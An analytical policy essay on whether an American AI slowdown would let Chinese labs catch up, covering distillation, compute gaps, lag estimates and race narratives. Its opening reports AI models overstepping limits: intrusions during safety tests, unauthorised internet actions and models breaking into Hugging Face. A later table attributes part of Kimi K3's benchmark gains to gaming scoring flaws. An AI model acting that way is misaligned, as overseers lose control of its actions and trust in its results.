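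Anthropic has had accidents as well. According to 刘, it disclosed in July that safety tests of its models had led to three intrusions. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the newest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test. A defender could say that OpenAI became careful only after a public embarrassment, or that it was following Anthropic's example. But if Anthropic's example has made its rivals more careful, they are now less dangerous successors than they used to be.

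### Whether Anthropic sped up its rivals

Anthropic's critics think it has affected other American labs mainly by speeding them up. They argue that having another competitor for customers, staff and investors gave OpenAI and Google one more reason to hurry.

There is some evidence of competitive pressure between American labs. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue rose by 18 percent to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's passed $11.5 billion. 刘 cites foreign press reports that OpenAI's results disappointed some of its shareholders, who wanted the company to catch up with Anthropic. The reports appeared within a day of OpenAI's announcement that it had paused training for safety. OpenAI paused anyway, so the pressure was not decisive, but it must have made pausing harder.

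In Gan's model, too, a new lab speeds up the rest. Two racing labs take 27.7 months to get through takeoff, three take 18, and four or five take 14.6. However, much of the difference between two labs and three comes from Gan's assumption that the industry's total danger stays the same however many labs there are. Each of two labs is then responsible for half the danger, so it has a stronger reason to be careful than each of three would. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, Gan's equations give about 20 months for two labs, and a third lab shortens that by only about two months.

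People who doubt that Anthropic made much difference point out that well-known AI researchers had no trouble raising money, so a similar company would probably have appeared anyway. Anthropic also didn't start the commercial chatbot race, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before Anthropic released Claude. Anthropic's later growth supports the critics' case better than its founding does, because by 2026 OpenAI's investors could see the pace Anthropic was setting.

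If Anthropic spurred its American rivals on, as critics say, those rivals would have moved more slowly without it. If Chinese labs had still kept up their own pace, America's lead might now be smaller. Defenders can use this argument, but they then have to admit that Anthropic brought dangerous AI closer, which is the critics' main complaint.

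## How American advances reach Chinese labs

Premise 3 assumes that Chinese labs would keep up their pace even if the frontier ahead of them moved more slowly. But they mostly reach a capability after American labs have shown it, partly by learning from American work. They learn from published research, from proof that something is possible, from distillation, and from using American models as research tools. An American slowdown would affect each of these channels differently.

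### Published research and open models

In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Arbel and Tokson point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that OpenAI then used it to overtake Google. Chinese labs could read Google's paper too. Developers get even more from an open-weight model because they can build directly on its parameters. DeepSeek, for example, built some versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama.

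If American AI research slowed, Chinese labs could still use everything already public. Fewer new papers would appear, but American companies now keep many of their most valuable methods secret, so Chinese labs would lose less than they would have in 2017.

American companies also draw on Chinese advances. According to Arbel and Tokson, Meta reportedly set up teams of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had made R1. In March 2026 the American company Cursor launched a coding model, Composer 2. Moonshot confirmed in a post, reproduced by Willison (2026), that Composer 2 was built on its open-weight Kimi K2.5. *America First* also grants that Chinese labs pioneered several techniques now central to American models.

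The evidence suggests that Chinese labs can do more than copy, and would keep advancing even if they had nothing left to copy. Moonshot says, for instance, that changes to design and training made its Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability. Some of those changes may have started as American ideas, but Moonshot's researchers still had to make them work.

### Proof that something can be done

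In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Researchers had long speculated that letting models compute more while answering would give them new abilities. OpenAI said little about how it had built o1, but Arbel and Tokson argue that the release settled the main question of whether the approach would work on a large scale. Competitors then moved their efforts to a target they knew they could reach, and DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1.

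Knowing that an approach works is especially valuable to a lab with too little compute for many failed experiments. But the four months between o1 and R1 is a short time to start from nothing. DeepSeek may already have had similar work under way, in which case o1 mainly gave it a reason to commit more to that work. We can't tell from one example how much sooner R1 arrived because of o1.

American advances can reach Chinese labs even when outsiders cannot use the new model. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, only to selected partners, but it told the public what the model could do. By the end of September, Anthropic was warning that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Z.ai had much less opportunity to train on Mythos's outputs than on those of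 a public model, so it must have reached that level largely by other means.

If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would see fewer proofs that an approach works and would spend more on approaches that fail. They would lose the same information if American labs kept up their research but stopped announcing results, and the American labs would move further ahead.

### How distillation works

A lab that distills a rival's stronger model sends it many questions or tasks and trains its own model on the answers. The lab can also use the rival's model to grade its own model's attempts, then train on those that scored well. Labs mostly use this data in post-training, the stage after pretraining that improves skills such as reasoning, coding and using tools.

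Labs outside China also distill other companies' models. According to Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally do this to one another. The American complaint is about the scale of Chinese distillation and about labs that get access by deception.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

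| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | What the lab was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and tool use |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic concluded that the rapid progress of Chinese labs depends "in significant part" on capabilities they extract from American models.

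Anthropic competes with these labs and campaigns for tighter controls on them, so it has reasons to present its findings as strongly as it can. But there is plenty of other evidence that the practice is widespread. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using the outputs of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. OpenAI has also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. The main disagreement is over how much distillation helps the Chinese labs.

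### How much distillation explains

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who helps build the American open model Olmo, tried to estimate how much data Moonshot and MiniMax had collected. If each exchange ran to between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, the two labs would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. The equivalent training set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion, and Lambert thought ten times as many would be reasonable. So the two labs had enough material to improve their post-training substantially.

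DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, though, would have had a negligible effect. Lambert added that a stronger model's answers sometimes make the student model worse, and that getting any benefit from them is a research problem. He did not think distillation was crucial to what these labs could do, and he doubted that anyone could easily express its effect in months of lag.

Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek used Claude far less than the other two labs did, yet makes some of China's most powerful models. This is weak evidence against the importance of distillation, because Claude probably wasn't DeepSeek's only source. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested the outputs of OpenAI's models. Arbel and Tokson note that DeepSeek's V3 also repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT.

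There is also a technical reason for doubt. Many of the largest recent gains in mathematics and coding came from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts each problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. The model has to learn from its own attempts, which take most of the compute to generate, so a lab can't substitute answers from Claude.

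Distilled examples help at the start, because a model that never solves a problem has no successes to learn from, but a lab can manage without them. DeepSeek trained one early version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples of reasoning, and the model still learned to reason, though less efficiently. Later in training, the hard part is building a wide range of problems and checks that the model can't cheat, which labs mostly have to do for themselves.

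Even so, a stronger model can help with reinforcement learning. Anthropic says that distillers use Claude to write tens of thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers. Grading by a model matters most in fields such as writing or legal work, where no program can check whether an answer is right.

Kevin Xu, who writes about the technology industry in both countries, visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, including the three that Anthropic accused. His *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* (2026) explains distillation as a shortcut to data. American labs pay specialist firms millions of dollars for human experts' work. China has no comparable industry, and one team told Xu's group that it had tried Chinese suppliers and found the quality poor. Independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are therefore short of good data. Labs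 inside large companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance need distillation less because they can draw on their parent companies' other businesses.

Xu expects a complete cut-off to be a temporary setback, mainly for the independent labs. He argues that Chinese companies would build a data industry if they needed one, and that this is far easier than building the most advanced chipmaking machines. This is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how long it would take, and a one-year setback would matter a great deal when the American lead is around seven months.

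### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 15, 2026, and it ranked near the top of several benchmarks. A week later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that a Moonshot employee replied that Fable 5 had become public only on July 1, and joked that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days.

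The dates show that Fable 5 can't have contributed to most of K3's training. But Moonshot could have used it in the last stage of post-training, or distilled earlier Claude models. K3 sometimes identifies itself as Claude, about one time in ten by one tester's count. *On Kimi K3*, a review of the model, also cites an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that K3's pretraining was about eight months behind the frontier. Its post-training was closer, as one would expect from a lab that distills. The review concluded that distillation was clearly part of the explanation for K3, but nowhere near all of it.

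Some testers found K3 surprisingly weak at hacking for a model so good at code. One suggested that Chinese labs find it hard to distill this skill because American models refuse hacking requests. If so, these refusals didn't hold Z.ai back for long, since its GLM-5.3 was apparently very good at hacking two months later.

Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher, offered a numerical guess at where K3's "outsized benchmark gains" came from:

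| Suggested source | Share |
|---|---|
| Tuning the model towards benchmarks | 25% |
| Tuning it towards common uses, with shallow generalisation | 20% |
| Cheating and exploiting flaws in how tasks are scored | 20% |
| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
| Innovations that Western frontier models did not already have | 10% |
| Underlying gains that carry over to unfamiliar tasks | 10% |

These figures are very uncertain. Leech posted them as a guess within days of the launch, and *America First* raises the question of how confident he would be in them. They divide up only the part of K3's scores that seemed surprisingly high, so they don't mean that K3 owes 15 percent of its ability to Claude. In a preliminary result on Epoch's index, K3 was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. If the factors in the top three rows mostly inflate scores without making the model more capable, distillation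 accounts for 15 of the remaining 35 points, or more than two-fifths of the real surprise.

Leech attributed only 3 of the 15 points to imitating Claude's outputs and the other 12 to using frontier models to grade or select training material. A model doesn't have to be the newest to do that work, so Chinese labs could probably keep much of this benefit for a while if American labs stopped improving their models.

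### When access tightened

The best public evidence so far of what happens when Chinese labs lose access to American models and chips came in November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, from unnamed sources, that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One source said better American safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Z.ai had still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but new American limits on renting chips abroad could delay the model into 2027.

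Going by these dates, the safeguards set Z.ai back by perhaps a month or two. In the meantime it released GLM-5.4, which it built on an older, smaller model and says performs as well as models about three times the size. So Z.ai slowed down but didn't stop, much as Xu predicted. But the crackdown had only started, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* took a much gloomier view of the combined pressure on chips and model access.

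Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reported that Moonshot found other models to learn from as OpenAI and Anthropic blocked its access. If Anthropic withdrew from the frontier altogether, Chinese labs could likewise turn to other models. They might lose the best model to distill from for certain skills, but they would still have several good ones.

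### American models as research tools

Chinese engineers can also use American models to write code, run experiments and find mistakes. Anthropic's *2028* lists this separately from distillation as a way Chinese labs speed up their research. Using the models this way gives the labs labour as soon as they have access.

If American models stopped improving but remained available, Chinese labs would keep the help they have now but miss later improvements. If they lost access completely, they would have to rely on their own models. In July, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, judged K3 to be about as good at agentic coding as the best public models from the first quarter of the year. A lab that had to switch would therefore lose several months of progress in its tools. That loss will matter more as AI does a larger share of research, although Leech doubted that Chinese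 labs had enough compute to automate much of their research.

Anthropic has tried to close this channel and to stop distillation. It already didn't sell Claude in China, and in September 2025 it stopped selling to companies elsewhere that are more than half owned by Chinese firms. Amodei later said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue.

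On its own, the ban does not seem to have slowed the leading Chinese labs much. K3 came out ten months later, with apparent traces of Claude in its behaviour. The detection and blocking that American labs had in place by November 2026 seem to have done more than the ban.

The ban probably sent some customers to Chinese developers, since a company that can no longer buy Claude has to use something else. The lost revenue is small for Anthropic, but even part of it would mean more to a young Chinese lab. Customers also generate data about real use, which Xu says the independent labs lack. But serving customers takes chips that a lab's researchers also need, and Moonshot had so little computing power to spare when it launched K3 that it paused new subscriptions.

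### The tension in Anthropic's position

When Anthropic argues for tighter controls, it says that Chinese labs have stayed close to the frontier through talent, gaps in the chip controls, and distillation of American models. Amodei predicts that authoritarian countries would simply keep going. Both claims can be true only if those countries would keep going more slowly. But then China's pace depends partly on what American labs do, which contradicts premise 3.

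Anthropic could answer that chips matter much more than distillation. Chinese labs would keep all their chips during an American slowdown, so they might carry on almost as before. This position is consistent, and *2028* does call compute the most important ingredient. But it is hard to combine with the claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on extracting capabilities from American models. The more Chinese labs depend on those models, the more an American slowdown would slow them too.

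Anthropic's critics have the same problem in reverse. Those who dismiss complaints about distillation because it explains little of Chinese labs' progress can't also argue that an American pause would slow China by leaving those labs without newer American models to distill.

*America First* suggests that pacing American models might slow both countries. It adds that American labs could keep their lead by slowing the release of new capabilities much more than their internal research. That would hold back followers but do less to reduce the danger from models still in internal testing, such as the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face.

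The usual reply is that a follower that loses its source slows down but does not stop. How much this matters depends on whether America stops or only slows. Suppose China is 7 months behind and moving at the same speed as America. Part of its progress is its own, and the rest comes from learning, which gets harder as the gap narrows and there is less left to learn. If America's normal pace is 1, China's pace is

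g + (1 − g) × G/7

where g is the pace China could manage alone and G is the gap, measured in months of progress at America's normal pace. The table follows from this formula.

| China's pace alone (g) | If America stops | If America halves its pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | China draws level in 7 months | China draws level in 14 months |
| 0.8 | China draws level in 8 months | China draws level in 18 months |
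| 0.5 | China draws level in 10 months | The gap keeps shrinking but never quite closes |
| 0.2 | China draws level in 14 months | The gap settles at 2.6 months |

If America stopped, China's dependence on American advances would not hold it back for long. Even if Chinese labs could manage only a fifth of their present pace alone, they would catch up in just over a year, because at first they would still have 7 months of American progress to learn from. A plan for a long American halt therefore can't rely on Chinese labs being stuck. Whether they could then take the lead is a separate question.

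If America only slows down, the reply is much weaker. China never catches up if America's reduced pace is at least as fast as the pace China could manage alone. So *America First* could be right about a slowdown even though the same reasoning fails for a halt. Nobody has measured g, and it probably differs between labs. Xu's account implies that it is higher for Alibaba and ByteDance than for Moonshot. Leech's 15 percent isn't enough to determine g, because it leaves out published research, proofs of possibility and the use of American models as tools.

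This changes little if only one American lab holds back. In the formula, G is the distance to the best American model, whoever makes it. If Anthropic slowed down while OpenAI and Google continued, Chinese labs would have almost as much to learn from as before and would progress at nearly their present pace. Premise 3 is therefore close to true for a single lab, but only because its American rivals would still be at the frontier, which makes premise 2 doubtful.

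## Catching up and overtaking

Copying could bring a Chinese lab level with the best American one but not past it, because there would be no better model left to learn from. China could take America's place only if its labs could then advance faster on their own than American labs were advancing at the time. The lag affects how soon Chinese labs would catch up, and compute has a large effect on whether they would then overtake American labs.

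### How long the lag is

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the American lead at 39 points, or 2.7 percent, in March 2026. The points come from a leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A 39-point lead means people would choose the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. The percentage lead means very little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink it to 1.6 percent without any change in the models.

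Most other estimates are in months. Epoch AI compares the two countries on its Capabilities Index, where every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. The US government's estimates come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which runs its own tests. Its British counterpart, AISI, measures how far open-weight models trail in hacking, and repeated its July estimate in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Within days of the launch of Moonshot's Kimi K3, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 placed it on two indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Dan Wang gave a more general judgement in *America and China*, an essay for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency.

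| Date | Source | What it compares | Chinese or open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to end of 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
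| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Best open-weight models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| November 2026 | Freedom Frequency | Leading labs in general | 6 to 9 months |

In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. CAISI did not give these results in months, so the lags in the table come from subtracting those dates.

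The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 was strong at code. Epoch estimates how difficult each test is, then infers the general ability that best explains all of a model's results. By October the two indexes put different countries ahead in one comparison. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Moonshot's new model had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. That same week, GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index.

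Results vary even more by field. In one test, models produce spreadsheets, presentations and other office work from thousands of files. Kimi K3 came second with a rating of 1,543, just behind Claude Fable 5 on 1,574, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). Days later, British and American government testers gave K3 an overall score of 32.2 percent for cyberattack ability, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

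The lag also depends on whether one looks backwards or forwards. Looking back, scaling01 found that American models had first been as good as K3 about five months before it. Looking ahead, the same analyst projected from the Chinese trend that a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027. Mythos dates from April 2026, so that is a lag of 11 months. The forecast concerned general ability. In hacking, Z.ai seems to have matched Mythos much sooner, since Anthropic was already comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos in September.

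The amount of progress made in a month also varies. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. But Epoch AI had also found that the frontier was advancing by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months. The two findings are consistent only if the frontier had recently moved faster than its trend. According to Epoch AI, the frontier's best score had already risen almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. If the leader is speeding up, a follower that stays seven months behind falls further behind in capability.

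Most of these estimates measure the lag from release dates. scaling01 thinks that American labs test their models for longer before release, which could add a month to the true lag, and that they were holding back their strongest models in July. For broad ability, I put more weight on Epoch and CAISI than on the Artificial Analysis index, so six to eight months seems a reasonable estimate of the lag for 2026.

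### Three routes for a lab short of compute

In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argued that even if American labs pulled ahead again, China had shown that it could close the gap quickly. That speed is weak evidence that a lab could go on to lead. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models passing American ones in late 2027, but on Epoch's index the lines never cross. Both projections extrapolate from the progress Chinese labs made while they had American labs to follow, so neither is a good guide to how fast they would improve after catching up.

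Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) sets out three ways in which a lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute might still compete:

1. It can invent better algorithms and improve its data faster than they do.
2. It can replicate their innovations.
3. It can use their models, for example through distillation.

Only invention can take a lab past the frontier, because replication and distillation both start from something the leader already has. To narrow the gap, each route also has to help the poorer lab more than the richer one. If both adopt the same technique, a lab with ten times the compute keeps that advantage.

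There is a reasonable case that scarcity encourages invention. DeepSeek developed several techniques that save compute, and a lab with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after the 2022 export controls, Chinese research shifted towards subjects such as compressing models and running them more efficiently. However, the study measured what researchers worked on, not how far ahead the work put them, and running models more efficiently doesn't necessarily make the best ones more capable.

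Epoch thinks richer labs probably invent faster. Labs use most of their compute for experiments, so a lab with more of it can test more ideas, and some innovations save more compute at larger scales. Richer labs can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

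Replication can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But a lab that immediately understood a rival's new method would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep advancing in the meantime. Richer labs can also copy poorer ones, especially when the poorer ones publish their models. Epoch guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of several, but less than ten.

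Epoch concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't make up the whole difference, but does not rule it out. A lab that has caught up needs only one large breakthrough to go ahead. If a Chinese lab made a discovery as important as reasoning models, it might lead for a few months. Unless American labs were holding back, they could then follow it as DeepSeek followed OpenAI's o1, but with far more compute.

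### The compute gap

Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that America's real advantage is its compute, which is about nine times China's, rather than its research lead of a few months. Other estimates of the ratio are lower. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77 percent of total compute and China 12 percent, or just over six to one, and Wang puts the ratio at roughly seven to one.

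The gap is much smaller in data-centre capacity, which depends on buildings and electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, counted 56 gigawatts in the United States and just over 24 in China. China lacks enough good chips to put in its data centres.

Parrack estimates that the leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, not nine times. He estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when the two labs' models are equally capable. Speed increases less than compute because researchers often need the result of one experiment to design the next. The two estimates imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, so four times the compute would roughly double it.

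Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. Parrack points out that if the two countries' models were equally good, America could still put about nine times as many AI workers into its economy and armed forces. So a Chinese model at the top of a ranking would not by itself give China more AI labour than America.

### Where Chinese labs get their chips

Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic campaigns for tighter controls, but Epoch researchers Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, also put Huawei's output at about 4 percent of Nvidia's. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

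Huawei's share can fall while its production grows, because Nvidia is improving faster. In 2026 Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to a chip's processors. Nvidia has 73 times as much. In its full report, Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to reduce that to 11 times by 2028, but it also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9. Huawei would then produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Even if it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home, it would reach only about 11 percent.

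Satellite images show the same shortage. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres, but Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that it has about 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that in September Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand in China.

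Chinese labs have more compute than these figures suggest, because they also use American chips. Anthropic's paper notes that American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites reports that DeepSeek trained a recent model on banned chips, and that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia. Export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting chips abroad until the United States began to restrict this in November.

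Several Chinese executives have described the shortage themselves. Epoch AI noted in April that Tang Jie of Z.ai had said the gap with America might be widening. According to TheWhiteBox, a technology newsletter, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models put the chance of beating OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20 percent or less. Anthropic reports that an executive at another large Chinese company told an interviewer that access to restricted American chips made a "huge, really huge" difference. Executives who want those chips have a reason to emphasise the shortage, but they also have investors and recruits to impress, so their pessimism is somewhat credible. Still, a 20 percent chance matters to someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be a disaster.

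### Three objections to the compute argument

Parrack considers three ways the argument from compute could fail. One is that China might pool its compute in a single project while American companies kept theirs separate. If America had nine times as much compute as China, an American lab with a ninth of the country's compute would match the Chinese project. A lab with a fifth would have 1.8 times as much compute as the project and, by the square-root rule, would work about a third faster. Pooling would therefore remove most of America's advantage in research speed, but it would put China ahead only if American compute were spread very thinly among companies.

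Export controls might also fail while America was slowing down. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. A policy change in Washington could therefore do more for Chinese labs than years of work at Huawei. This objection is more serious than the one about pooling, because American governments have repeatedly changed the controls, and chips that have reached China are hard to take back.

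The remaining objection is that America might lose its lead by accident. Estimates of the lag vary widely, so a government that thought it had seven months to spare might have only four. Thieves could also wipe out the lead overnight by copying a model's parameters, and Parrack warns that American labs are not on course to protect themselves against a hostile state. With more compute, American labs could probably regain the lead, but that would help little if China had attacked while it was ahead.

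### An example of overtaking

An example shows the difference between catching up and overtaking. Suppose Chinese labs are 7 units of progress behind American labs, where one unit is what American labs achieve in a month at full speed. While Chinese labs are behind, they copy and advance by 1 unit a month. Once they catch up, they have nothing to copy and advance at their unaided pace.

If American labs slow to half speed, the gap closes by half a unit a month and China draws level after 14 months. It then takes the lead only if its own pace, without copying, is more than 0.5 units a month. At 0.7 it gains 0.2 units a month, so after another ten months it is 2 units ahead. At 0.4 it can't get ahead, but it stays close behind the American labs because it can copy again whenever it slips back.

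| American labs | Can China copy? | China's own pace is 0.7 | China's own pace is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half speed | Yes | Level after 14 months, then leads | Level after 14 months, then follows |
| Stopped | Yes | Level after 7 months, then leads | Level after 7 months, then leads |
| Half speed | No | Level after 35 months, then leads | Never level |
| Stopped | No | Level after 10 months, then leads | Level after 17.5 months, then leads |

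If American labs stop for long enough, any Chinese progress eventually puts China ahead, and blocking copying only delays this. If American labs merely slow down, it matters much more whether China can copy. If China advances at 0.7 units a month without copying, a block postpones parity from 14 months to almost three years. If it advances at only 0.4, the gap under a block grows by 0.1 units a month.

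If the leading American lab's research is 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, as Parrack estimates, the Chinese lab's pace is roughly 1 ÷ 1.9, or 0.53. If American labs worked at half speed, the Chinese lab would need more than three years after drawing level to get one unit ahead. By the square-root rule, an American compute advantage of about four to one would bring the Chinese lab's pace down to 0.5. At ten to one, which is closer to Epoch's comparison, it would be about 0.3. A fairly small change in China's access to chips could therefore determine whether it leads or follows when American labs work at half speed.

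These results apply if every American lab slows down. If only one slowed down while its rivals continued at full speed, a Chinese lab's own pace would have to be above 1 for it to take the lead. None of the compute estimates suggests that a Chinese lab's pace is that high.

### What could break the example

The example probably lets China catch up too easily, because it ignores how copying gets harder as the gap narrows. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that an American slowdown would also leave Chinese labs with worse algorithms to steal. Theft of a finished model, by contrast, could bring China level at once. But it would not raise China's own pace, so if American labs moved at half speed, a Chinese lab at 0.4 would still be a follower.

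A Chinese lab's pace after catching up would depend partly on how well America enforced its controls. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own compute, talent and data, and those that come from America. The American category includes smuggled chips and training environments bought from American suppliers, and a lab could keep using both after it caught up.

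The example also assumes that American labs stay at half speed whatever happens. If they returned to full speed when China caught up, a Chinese lab whose own pace was 0.7 would fall behind again. But the American labs might not notice in time that China had caught up if the Chinese lab kept its best model private.

AI that speeds up AI research could change the example most. If no lab slows down, it should favour America, because American labs have better models and more chips to run them on. In April, Epoch expected that this could widen the gap even if the difference in compute stayed the same. During an American slowdown, it could favour China. Suppose American labs limit themselves to half speed, or 0.5, while a Chinese lab whose own pace is 0.4 uses its new model freely for research. If the model makes its research more than 25 percent faster, the Chinese lab passes 0.5 and takes the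 lead. Each better model could then speed up work on the next, and a small lead could grow quickly.

The Chinese lab's speedup would depend on its compute, because AI systems doing research run on chips and need more chips for their experiments. Gavin Leech doubts that Chinese labs could automate much of their research, which is a reason to expect a small effect in 2026. That reason is weaker if the slowdown lasts several years, since Chinese labs could acquire more chips in that time and later models might need fewer chips to do the same work.

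## Whether China is competing for the same place

Even with enough chips, a Chinese lab would pass the Americans only if it were trying to. Premise 1 concerns a single leading place, and people who use the argument assume both countries want it. If Beijing mainly wants robots in its factories and cheap AI in its hospitals, an American slowdown at the frontier might change very little in China.

### Who says there is a race

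Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, calls it a "dangerous fiction" that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to dominate the world for good. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes him accepting that AI might at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, but he doubts that China is acting on that belief.

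*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article by one of his co-authors, traces the story's history. American fears date from 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and said OpenAI would need billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

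According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Washington policymakers in 2021 and 2022 worried first about the misuse of advanced AI in general, and only later about China reaching AGI before the United States.

This history is good evidence that American companies had reasons to exaggerate, but a company can also profit from a true warning. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that officials and companies in China as well as the United States use the idea of an arms race to resist regulation.

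The other half of the case is that the real race is among American companies, and spending supports this. In testimony to a House committee in April, Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, said that Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had raised about $2 billion in total, less than a sixth of what Microsoft had put into OpenAI.

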